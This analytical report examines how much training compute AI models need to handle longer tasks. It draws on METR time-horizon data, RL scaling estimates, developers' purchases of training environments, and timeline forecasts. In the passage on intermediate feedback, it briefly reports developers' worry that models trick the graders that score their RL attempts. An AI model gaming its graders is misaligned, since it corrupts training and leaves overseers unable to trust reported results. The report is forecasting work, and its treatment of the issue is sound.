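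The calculation is partly circular, which weakens its case against the generalisation view. Researchers define effective compute by results. If they used task horizons as the result, they would attribute all the growth that hardware couldn't explain to better methods, and the calculation would return whatever multiplier they had assumed. Epoch's factor of 3 avoids this because it is based on loss, but it leaves out much of what helps with long tasks, including RL. The Redwood author prefers about 4.5, which he calls a best guess from eyeballing recent progress, and this brings the circularity back.

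Better sample efficiency causes a further difficulty because it is a form of algorithmic progress. If a new pre-training recipe let a model learn ten-hour tasks from 10,000 episodes instead of 100,000, someone who holds the generalisation view would count this as evidence for it. Measures of effective compute would count the 90,000 saved episodes as extra compute, as if the developer had run them. The higher multipliers therefore estimate how much compute longer tasks would need if methods did not improve, while the lower ones estimate how much developers have actually used.

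METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that scores on the company's ability index had been growing about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributed most of it to AI assistance in research.

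If index scores translate into horizons at a constant rate, the logarithm of the horizon also grew 1.9 times as fast. A multiplier of 6 would then have dropped to about 2.6, even with compute growing as before. The drop would have come only from Anthropic finding better methods faster, not from any change in the properties of long tasks.

The evidence for this is hard to check because Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam argues that part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

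### Compute that nobody outside can count

Developers do not publish the training compute of their closed 2026 models, which have the longest horizons, so the yearly factor of 5 is an extrapolation for those models. It also describes the largest training runs, which may not be the runs that produced the models on METR's chart. The Redwood author noted in May 2025 that, apart from xAI with Grok 3, most developers seemed not to have kept in service any model trained with much more compute than GPT-4. He thought a new model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods would not be much worse than o3. If he was right, horizons grew from 4 minutes to an hour and a half mostly through better methods.

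RL makes growth in total training compute harder to estimate because developers started with so little of it. OpenAI reported using ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, supposes for illustration that this raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. The Redwood author guessed that the RL run for o3 took about as much processor time as pre-training GPT-4. The task horizon grew from about 40 minutes for o1 to 90 for o3. If both models had equal pre-training, Ord's illustration and the Redwood guess imply very different increases in total training compute over that period.

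| What one counts | Growth from o1 to o3 | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute alone | 10 times | about 700 |
| All training, with Ord's illustration | 1.09 times | 1.3 |
| All training, if RL for o3 equalled pre-training | 1.8 times | 5.5 |

Each view has a row that appears to support it. The middle row is low only because the developer multiplied a very small amount by ten, so it is weaker evidence for generalisation than it appears.

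That can't continue once RL uses as much compute as pre-training. From that point, the first tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. If that first increase lengthened the horizon by the same factor as the step from o1 to o3, the multiplier for all training would be over 120. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while total training compute had at most doubled, and that another millionfold increase in RL compute would require a million times as much total compute.

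*METR Time Horizons* similarly predicts that growth in task horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, when RL takes up a sizable share of compute spending. No slowdown was visible by November 2026, when METR still found exponential growth on tasks with checkable answers. Either RL still had room to grow, or better methods made up for the lack of room. Outsiders don't have the compute figures to tell which.

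### How well RL scales

Ord's essay is the main attempt to measure how much RL compute improves leading models. It starts from two charts of o1's score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with the model. One plots the score against RL compute and the other against inference compute, which the model uses while working on a problem. Both lines are roughly straight on logarithmic horizontal axes that cover about a hundredfold increase in compute.

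Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times more RL compute. The training curve for o3 is consistent with this, since its score rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. o3 also needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, which is the saving expected from a tenfold increase in RL compute if RL has half the slope of inference.

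Earlier estimates equated a hundredfold increase in training compute with a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Combining these estimates with a comparison of RL and inference scaling, Ord concludes that matching one step in the GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take about a million times more RL compute. His October essay allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability at relatively little extra compute, from ten times more RL. The later paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two", from ten or a hundred times more.

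Ord linked this poor return to the small amount of information in a pass-or-fail score. A reader objected that this doesn't explain it, because a constant inefficiency wouldn't flatten the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for every gain, the curve would shift right by four tenfold steps, but each further tenfold increase would bring as much improvement as in pre-training. The curve would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on. The reader suggested that this could happen as success rates rise, as episodes get longer, or as the model practises too long on a narrow set of problems.

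Ord accepted the objection and worked out how much episode length could explain. During the RL training of DeepSeek's R1, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so total compute grew with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times more compute allowed only ten times more steps. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if attempts had stayed the same length.

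The tenfold rule uses the same arithmetic, so some of the poor return that Ord observed may come from the extra compute that longer answers take. But R1's answers grew longer on the same problems, so the example doesn't show how much compute models would need for problems that take people longer.

It also leaves part of the gap unexplained. Ord's figures imply that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pre-training for the same gain. The reader guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many, and expected the difference to shrink as developers spent more on good training problems. If that guess is right, matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, rather than the million times implied by Ord's figures.

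Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how much Ord can infer from the charts, since OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes and he was reading slopes from a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one published comparison, at far lower compute than o1 or o3, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. The paper adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was still a small part of total training compute, and that methods have probably improved since.

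The reply also argues that high running costs don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of this fall could be an illusion, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

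Epoch agrees with Ord that RL mostly helps by letting models make good use of longer outputs. The 10,000-fold figure comes from competition mathematics, where task length never changed, and it is too weakly supported to use as a multiplier for long tasks.

### Longer thinking and larger tasks

If models reach longer horizons by using more inference, the trend overstates the effect of training compute, because it includes gains that users pay for on every task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that rising inference costs don't prove this is happening, because a larger task takes more work whoever does it.

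Suppose a programmer charges $100 an hour and an agent does an hour-long task for $5. If a newer agent does a ten-hour task for $50, inference spending has grown tenfold but is still 5% of what the programmer would charge. If the newer agent costs $800, that share rises to 80%, leaving little room to repeat the gain before hiring the programmer becomes cheaper. Redwood Research would call only the second case inference scaling.

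The post predicts that any given model will go through two stages as its inference budget grows. Up to some task length, doubling the budget roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete, as it does for a person. Beyond that length, extra inference helps less and less, and in domains where answers are easy to check, doubling the horizon might take eight times as much. A better model stays in the first stage for longer tasks. The author suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from extending this first stage, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he drew his charts with invented data.

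METR has since measured something close to this, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person produce the same improvement (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). METR used a public contest in which entrants train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no verified gains, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

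The better models were worth using over a wider range of budgets, as Redwood Research's account predicts. All of them still fell behind people at budgets above a few thousand dollars, but this was only one contest, and dozens of earlier improvements had already used the easy ideas.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably comes from code interpreters, automatic checking and the software that runs the agent. Growth from these sources would make the multiplier look too low, because they take little training compute. In 2025 the Redwood author thought such software had contributed almost nothing to general programming ability. METR chooses suitable software for each model it tests, so its series can't separate gains from the software from gains from the model.

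### Tasks that a program can score

METR's tasks also resemble the ones that developers train on. RL works best when a program can check the answer, and a program checks the answer to every task in the 228-task suite. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other ways the tasks differ from ordinary work, most of which METR had pointed out itself. For instance, the agent doesn't have to deal with other people or agents, and it rarely has to ration a limited resource. A low multiplier on such tasks may partly reflect training on similar ones.

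Models did worse when METR tested judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Records of real work provide a check on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks months after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Naam calculates that the horizon for 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google.

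Only the growth matters for the multiplier. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four percentages gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October. The horizon grows by a factor of 5 to 11 a year, depending on whether the fit allows the curve's slope to change between March and October. If compute grew by a factor of 5 a year, the multiplier is between 5 and 9.

Four percentages are limited evidence, and the human times are estimates. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the growth. Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If Naam is right, the multiplier for ordinary research work is higher than the one for METR's tasks.

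## What developers' training practice shows

Developers measure how well their models generalise but publish few of the results. The training data they buy is indirect evidence. A company that buys thousands of examples of spreadsheet work presumably doesn't expect its model to learn that work without them, though it may have other reasons for the purchase.

### The argument from purchased skills

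Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, turned this kind of evidence into an argument:

- Developers are buying expert demonstrations and RL environments for one skill after another. An environment is a piece of software, such as a copy of Excel, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results.
- A model that generalised as people do would not need them, since people don't rehearse every program they might one day have to use.
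- Current models therefore do not generalise as people do.

He argued that this poses a dilemma for anyone who expects AGI soon, which he defined as a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. If models will soon learn on the job, developers are wasting their money, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the purchases to expert systems, for which companies paid specialists to write down their reasoning as rules. Developers now pay doctors and PhDs for worked examples that models imitate.

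The first premise is well supported. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data describes job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two firms that recruit experts for developers. The firms want people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger paperwork and consultants to write market research. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. One interviewee put the price of a good replica of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

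Environments costing $1 billion would be a small part of a developer's costs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending was growing fourfold a year. At that growth rate, it spent about $26 billion in the twelve months to September, so the environments would equal about 4% of that. They would be a larger share of training costs, since much of the compute is used to serve customers.

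Patel also infers that data drive progress from how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch reported that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy training tricks that way. Yet six months earlier he had suggested that poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering stop any developer from keeping a lead, and staff and rumours spread training tricks too.

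The second premise is much harder to defend because it assumes that a model either learns as people do or doesn't learn at all. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's reply to an earlier essay by Patel. Greenblatt thinks people also learn on the job through something like RL, by noticing whether an action went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but that these are differences of degree and are shrinking. If he is right, a model could need fewer examples every year while its developer still found it worth buying some.

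### What a person reads and what a model reads

Patel calculates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train the largest models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, though it would be 50,000-fold for 10 trillion tokens and 500,000-fold for 100 trillion. He adds that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more training data, even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience are included.

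One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training before the person was born. Patel answers that the genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is too small, since a large model's parameters take up terabytes. At two bits per base pair, the genome is closer to 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and objectives for learning, and that the brain acquires the equivalent of parameters during life.

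This shows that people don't inherit a trained network, but a short set of instructions can still greatly reduce the data a learner needs. For example, a few lines of code can make an image model process every part of a picture in the same way, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each corner. Evolution may have given people many such shortcuts, so the objection still holds in a weaker form.

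Patel's better answer is that evolution can't explain how much training each additional skill takes. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, yet developers keep hiring experts to teach models already trained on most of the web.

The other common objection is that people also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that sensory experience would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which cuts the gap to somewhere between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. He replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra data can't be what makes people clever. But a blind person still hears and touches, and a deaf person still sees. Their example shows that no single one of these senses is essential, which is less than Patel needs. (He rejects a third objection, about the size of the brain, with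 the bound on what an infinitely large model would save.)

The count also ignores how many more subjects a model learns than a person does. No person learns medicine, tax law, forty programming languages and most of the world's written languages. If a model knows a thousand times as much as a graduate, the gap in reading per subject is far smaller than the gap in total reading, though nobody has a good way to measure the gap per subject.

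Even a fair count would provide little evidence about the compute multiplier, because an inefficiency of the same size at every task length would leave the multiplier unchanged. The comparison would matter for the tenfold rule if the gap grew or shrank as tasks got longer, but Patel gives no figures on whether it does.

### Teaching once for every user

Paying to teach a model a skill in advance can make sense even if the model learns well, because the developer pays once and every user benefits. Human employers can't copy a trained worker, so they have to train each one separately. Suppose 1,000 financial modelling tasks cost $2,000 each and the compute to train on them costs the same again, for a total of $4 million. If each customer would otherwise spend $50 teaching the model the same skill, the savings match the total cost at 80,000 customers.

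Patel accepts much of this. His 2026 essay imagines a person with a learning disability who must read every public GitHub repository to become a competent programmer. Training such a person would make no sense, but a developer can spread the cost of training an equally inefficient model over billions of sessions and still profit. In December 2025 he had already agreed that it makes sense to build in fluency with browsers and other common tools.

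Patel objects that most jobs depend on skills particular to one company. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel argues that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, whereas human workers are valuable because they can learn such tasks from a few words of correction.

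We can't tell from the purchases which explanation is right, because both predict that developers will buy examples of Word, Excel and merger paperwork, which millions of people use. The explanations differ over the macrophage case, where training in advance no longer saves anything and the question is how well models learn from a few corrections by a user.

A company with computing bills of $10 billion a quarter has good reason now to sell consultants a model that makes slides, whatever it expects of its research. Patel overlooks this need for revenue in arguing that a developer close to automating AI research would have no reason to teach its model PowerPoint, since the automated researcher could later solve learning in general.

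### Buying breadth

A second reply is that developers build these environments for what a model learns from all of them together. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel asked Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why companies build environments to teach a model Slack if it will soon learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill, just as pre-training wasn't meant to cover every document. He recalled that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary text, and that getting better at that text did little to improve it on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of web pages and began to generalise. It could continue a list of house sizes and prices, in effect doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it.

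He thinks RL is going through the same change, from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. He conceded that models need far more data than people do and called this a genuine puzzle, but guessed that it would not matter. He places pre-training somewhere between evolution and human learning, and places what a model learns from the text of a long session somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning.

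Amodei said Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no figures and has an obvious interest in making the claim. He was also slightly unsure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars. Patel pointed out that Amodei would not have that doubt if the models generalised well.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict a similar change in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* and estimate how much training it would take. They founded Mechanize, which sells training environments, so they too have a commercial interest. They start from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need about six years of continuous work to complete them. An RL run with a thousand times more compute than R1's would be comparable to the largest pre-training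 runs. If everything else stayed the same, it would need about 6,000 years of tasks, which they round up to 10,000.

This calculation assumes that compute is proportional to human working time, as the tenfold rule does. It shows only how many tasks a developer needs in order to use that much compute, and does not show that a model trained on 10,000 years of tasks would generalise.

The figure helps explain what developers buy. The table, calculated for this report, divides 10,000 years into tasks of different lengths and spreads a $1 billion budget over them.

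| Length of each task | Tasks in 10,000 years | Budget per task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 1 billion | $1 |
| 1 hour | 88 million | $11 |
| 1 week (40 hours) | 2.2 million | $460 |
| 1 month (167 hours) | 525,000 | $1,900 |

At $200 to $2,000 a task, a developer could reach 10,000 years of tasks only if each took a week or a month, and tasks that long would surely cost more than today's. Barnett and colleagues propose avoiding this expense by having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification. The copy can then be graded by checking whether it behaves identically to the original. Such projects could take a human months, and they reward a model for noticing and fixing its own mistakes. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the projects would teach management or planning outside software.

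Evidence is mixed on whether models gain abilities they weren't trained for. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that after OpenAI's o3 learned to use tools such as image zoom, it could work out where a photograph was taken, although nobody had trained it to do that. However, a founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, which agrees with what Tan and colleagues found in small models. In his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper, Ord predicted that new models would surprise their developers less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, arguing that RL teaches too little per attempt to produce abilities nobody aimed at.

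In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agree that they could settle their disagreement by measuring how well training on games, code and simulations carries over to messy real tasks. Narayanan said that strong transfer would count against his view that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. But testing transfer requires knowing what the model practised, which developers keep secret. OpenAI's GDPval test, for example, has over 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, and many of the tasks take a person several hours. SemiAnalysis reports that graders judged GPT-5.2's work as good as an expert's or better about 71% of the time, but outsiders can't tell how much of that came from transfer and how much from practice on similar tasks that OpenAI had bought.

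### How long the training tasks are

If models can do much longer tasks than they practise, that directly supports the generalisation view. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) give one of the few public figures for the length of practice tasks. In their experience as suppliers, an attempt at an advanced RL task averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, compared with 20,000 for the older software test SWE-bench Verified. They cite an Epoch estimate that the length of such attempts was growing fivefold a year, and they forecast 500,000 tokens within a year.

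At the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4, 64 attempts at a task would cost $480. Reusing each task five times would raise the total to $2,400 per task. The $2,400 figure was a forecast, though Barber and Denain quote it as a current cost. xAI's price includes its profit margin, so it probably overstates what developers pay for their own compute.

Converting tokens to hours of human work is too uncertain to show whether models transfer strongly from short tasks to long ones. At the rate Ord guessed for o3, 500,000 tokens correspond to about 45 minutes of human work. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, 16 times as long. But GPT-5.2 needed only about a ninth as many tokens as o4-mini for the same score on FrontierMath. If agents have become token-efficient to the same degree, 500,000 tokens would cover more than six hours of work, and most of the gap would disappear.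 The 500,000 figure is also an average, so some tasks in the set are longer.

However, Barber and Denain found growing interest in longer tasks, and one founder called them the future direction. This suggests that generalisation from shorter tasks isn't enough, because developers would have less reason to pay for long tasks if practice on hour-long ones fully prepared a model for week-long ones. But they might still want long tasks even then, since each one absorbs more compute and a developer needs fewer of them.

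When choosing task difficulty, several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One described a mixture in which the model at first never solves some tasks, solves others 5% of the time and solves others 30% of the time. After some training, the tasks it never solved become learnable, and the developer retires a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts.

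A model usually learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so practice on other tasks must have made the unsolved ones solvable. A low multiplier depends on this kind of transfer, and developers apparently plan their training around it. But the interviewee was talking about difficulty in general, and harder tasks are not always longer.

### Why longer tasks have not slowed progress

In 2025 Patel expected longer tasks to slow progress, because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could see whether it had done the job right. By April 2026 he thought progress had stayed fast and had perhaps accelerated. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, he invited essays on what the earlier reasoning had missed. That reasoning was that longer tasks provide less reward per FLOP, and that developers could not soon repeat the enormous increases in RL compute that had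 led from GPT-4 to o1 and o3.

One possible answer is that he misjudged the pace. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke argues that people easily notice when a model is less intelligent than they are but struggle to tell how much more intelligent it has become. That is a fair warning about impressions, but it doesn't explain the growth of METR's horizons, which don't rest on them.

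Another answer is that developers used their chips more efficiently. Goedecke cites a story that the first GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in a format too coarse to hold the total accurately. Fixing a bad enough error could outweigh the extra compute that longer tasks need. But a developer can fix each error only once, so a trend lasting years would require finding new errors to fix, and Goedecke has no data on how much compute such fixes saved.

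Better evidence for efficiency comes from hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Since generating attempts takes most of the compute in agent training, this capacity limits how many practice attempts a developer can run. If each attempt also grew about fivefold a year, as Erdil and colleagues expected, a developer whose capacity grew with the industry's could give its models nearly the same number of attempts each year at ever longer tasks. The match is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and paying customers compete for the same chips. On this explanation, the tenfold rule could be true, and progress stayed fast because developers had enough capacity to train on the longer tasks.

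The essay *Why is AI still scaling?* puts more weight on pre-training. It credits the jumps to Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to newly pre-trained models, along with better data and better software around the model, and argues that RL only amplifies what a model gained in pre-training. If so, developers achieved longer horizons partly through pre-training compute, which the multiplier has to include. The essay offers no measurements. It also says that GPT-5 was not built on a new pre-trained model, which fits poorly with its argument because GPT-5's horizon was about one and a half times o3's on the same METR suite.

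Goedecke also suggests that models gained traits other than intelligence, above all persistence. He recalls an experiment in which models refused to write out the hundreds of moves needed to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, although they could write out any short stretch or write a program to solve the whole puzzle. His "pet theory" is that training on longer and longer records of agents at work taught models that they could finish, so they stopped giving up. He offers no test of this, but *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories* gives it some support, since its agents persisted more after training on longer recordings. Models might learn persistence from few examples and apply it to tasks of any length, which would lower the multiplier a good deal. The gain would also come only once, since a model that already persists can't make further progress by giving up less.

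Mowshowitz disputes the first half of Patel's reasoning by arguing that a model can get feedback during a task. In Patel's example of an agent that files a tax return, he says a developer can train the agent separately on finding receipts, sorting expenses and filling in forms, and check each result immediately. He adds that people seldom work for hours on something that nobody could verify along the way. In controlled experiments by Kim, Cho and colleagues, rewards for subgoals stabilised training on long puzzles, which supports the idea that intermediate feedback helps. It is less clear whether the leading developers rely on it. Barber and Denain say that some graders score how far a model met its objective, but their interviewees worried most about models that trick the grader. Each intermediate check gives a model another opportunity to do so.

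Developers also keep successful attempts and use them as worked examples in later training, according to Barber and Denain. A new model can learn by imitating these examples, so the developer doesn't have to spend compute again on the failures that came before them. Patel similarly describes RL as a way of spending compute to find good data. Reusing successful attempts could offset much of the fall in reward per FLOP from one generation of models to the next, though the first success at each new task length would still take a lot of compute.

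Transfer from short tasks to long ones matters most for the generalisation view, and the best evidence for it still comes from the small models trained on Sudoku and on chained mathematics problems. For the leading models, the only evidence is Amodei's assurance and the uncertain comparison of training length with task horizon. A developer could test for such transfer by comparing the longest tasks in a model's training with the longest tasks the model can do.

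## What each answer implies for forecasts

A forecaster can turn a compute multiplier into a date by dividing two logarithms. If training compute grows *c* times a year and the multiplier is *M*, making the task horizon ten times longer takes:

Years = log *M* / log *c*

METR trusts its measurements up to 16 hours, and a working month of 167 hours is about ten times longer. The table shows how long it would take to get from 16 to 167 hours if only compute improved. The starting point for the dates is spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

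| Compute multiplier | Compute grows 5 times a year | Compute grows 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 years (end of 2026) | 1.6 years (late 2027) |
| 10 | 1.4 years (autumn 2027) | 3.3 years (summer 2029) |
| 100 | 2.9 years (early 2029) | 6.6 years (late 2032) |

Slower growth in compute makes each step take 2.3 times as long, so a higher multiplier means a longer delay. The delay is less than a year with a multiplier of three and nearly four years with a multiplier of 100. If the multiplier is close to one, as on the generalisation view, a slowdown causes very little delay.

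The multiplier and the growth rate have to refer to the same kind of compute. A multiplier that holds methods fixed should be used with the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a multiplier of 100 corresponds to 1.7 years instead of 2.9. A multiplier estimated from the compute developers actually used already includes the benefit of better methods, so applying it to a slowdown in compute growth assumes that methods will also improve more slowly.

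### Three forecasts from 2023

In *AI Timelines*, a written debate from 2023, Habryka asked three forecasters how many years it would take until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people did entirely remotely at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI and later led the writing of *AI 2027*, gave a median of 4 years. Cotra gave 13 years, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch, gave 40.

Kokotajlo expected developers to do nearly all training on short tasks and add a "cherry on top" of long ones, perhaps after a few years of tinkering. He guessed that a model pre-trained on 100 trillion predictions of the next moment would need at most 100 million examples of tasks a million seconds (about 280 hours) long. If each prediction counts as one second of experience, the two sets contain equal amounts of experience, and the long tasks at most double the compute. Between the two sets, the number of examples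 falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in task length. In Cotra's calculation, that ratio keeps compute the same at each level of length. His guess is therefore close to a pure form of the generalisation view, but he had no experiment to support it.

Cotra had largely accepted this by 2023. She had expected long training mainly because she thought a model would have to learn to pick up unfamiliar skills efficiently. She now thought AI could speed up research without that ability if developers trained it directly on the work. She compared such a system to a grizzly bear, which catches salmon by instinct but could not learn a very different skill. She still expected that overcoming its weaknesses, such as learning poorly from examples given during a session, would require larger models and more engineering than Kokotajlo expected. They also disagreed about whether such AI would arrive while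 developers could still scale up just by buying more of the available chips. Habryka, who ran the debate, thought these differences probably explained some but not most of the gap between their forecasts.

Erdil gave a 50% chance that forecasts based on compute captured most of what mattered. If they didn't, he saw no other clear path and defaulted to much longer timescales. He expected training runs to reach 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP within five to ten years but doubted that even 10<sup>30</sup> would produce a system that could replace people at most tasks. He thought models would keep strange gaps in their abilities and might lose coherence over long chains of thought.

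So none of the three used the tenfold rule to forecast a date. Much of the disagreement was about transfer, but they mostly meant transfer between subjects, such as from one kind of video game to another. Going from hour-long programming tasks to week-long ones is a different ability.

Progress since then has been faster than the two longer forecasts implied. Cotra had funded tests of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected models to master them in two to three years. In a later comment on Habryka's debate, she wrote that models were on course to do so in 1 to 1.5 years and that her forecast had shortened substantially. Erdil had guessed that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and models did it in under two. He later cut his median from 40 years to 30, saying that coherence over long tasks had improved only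 about as fast as he expected.

### Doublings that get easier

The AI Futures Project builds a falling multiplier into its models. Eli Lifland, who works on them, explained why in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Like METR, he argues that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI better than the best human at every task would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. He thinks this change is more likely to be gradual than sudden.

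His other argument, from the AI Futures Project, is that each increase in task length requires fewer new skills than the last. For example, a person who can manage a project for a month can usually manage one for a year. Planning, noticing mistakes and changing course help with every part of a long task, so a small improvement in these skills helps many times over.

In the models, the number of tenfold increases in effective compute needed to double the horizon is a fixed fraction of the number needed for the previous doubling. If the fraction is 0.9 and the first doubling takes twice the compute, the compute multiplier is 7.7 for the first tenfold increase in length, 4.2 for the second, 2.8 for the third and 2.0 for the fourth. The horizon becomes infinite at about 1,000 times the original compute. This assumption is close to the tenfold rule for short tasks and to the generalisation view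 for very long ones. In the formula from the digit experiment paper that Schulman co-wrote, the multiplier instead rises with length.

The forecast dates depend heavily on the fraction. The next table assumes that effective compute grows steadily and that the first doubling after 16 hours takes four months.

| Time for each doubling | 16 hours to a working month | 16 hours to a working year | Infinite horizon |
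|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 14 months | 28 months | never |
| 99% of the last | 13 months | 27 months | 33 years |
| 90% of the last | 12 months | 21 months | 3.3 years |
| 80% of the last | 11 months | 16 months | 20 months |

All four assumptions give forecast dates for month-long tasks that fall within three months of each other, but they give completely different dates for when the horizon becomes infinite. The assumptions are hard to distinguish using measurements up to 16 hours.

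Filan raised this problem in the interview, suggesting that someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well and have the horizon become infinite in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland agreed that forecasts will depend on intuition until researchers find a trend that more people accept. In the first model, he had set the fraction at 0.9 because it seemed reasonable. For the second, he estimated how hard various jumps in length would be without checking what dates his estimates implied, and also gave some weight to past data. He said his belief in faster growth doesn't depend much on the data so far.

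Filan also questioned whether a superhuman AI would have an infinite horizon under METR's definition. METR times people only on successful attempts. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain task, and it takes them an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is far better at the task than people in general, but it still falls short of a one-hour horizon at a 50% success rate. Lifland replied that he prefers a definition that lets people keep trying until they finish.

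The argument about skills also assumes that planning and error correction work equally well at any length, but in *SkillHorizon* the share of failed goals that models repaired fell as the workload grew. If that continues on longer tasks, each doubling may get harder.

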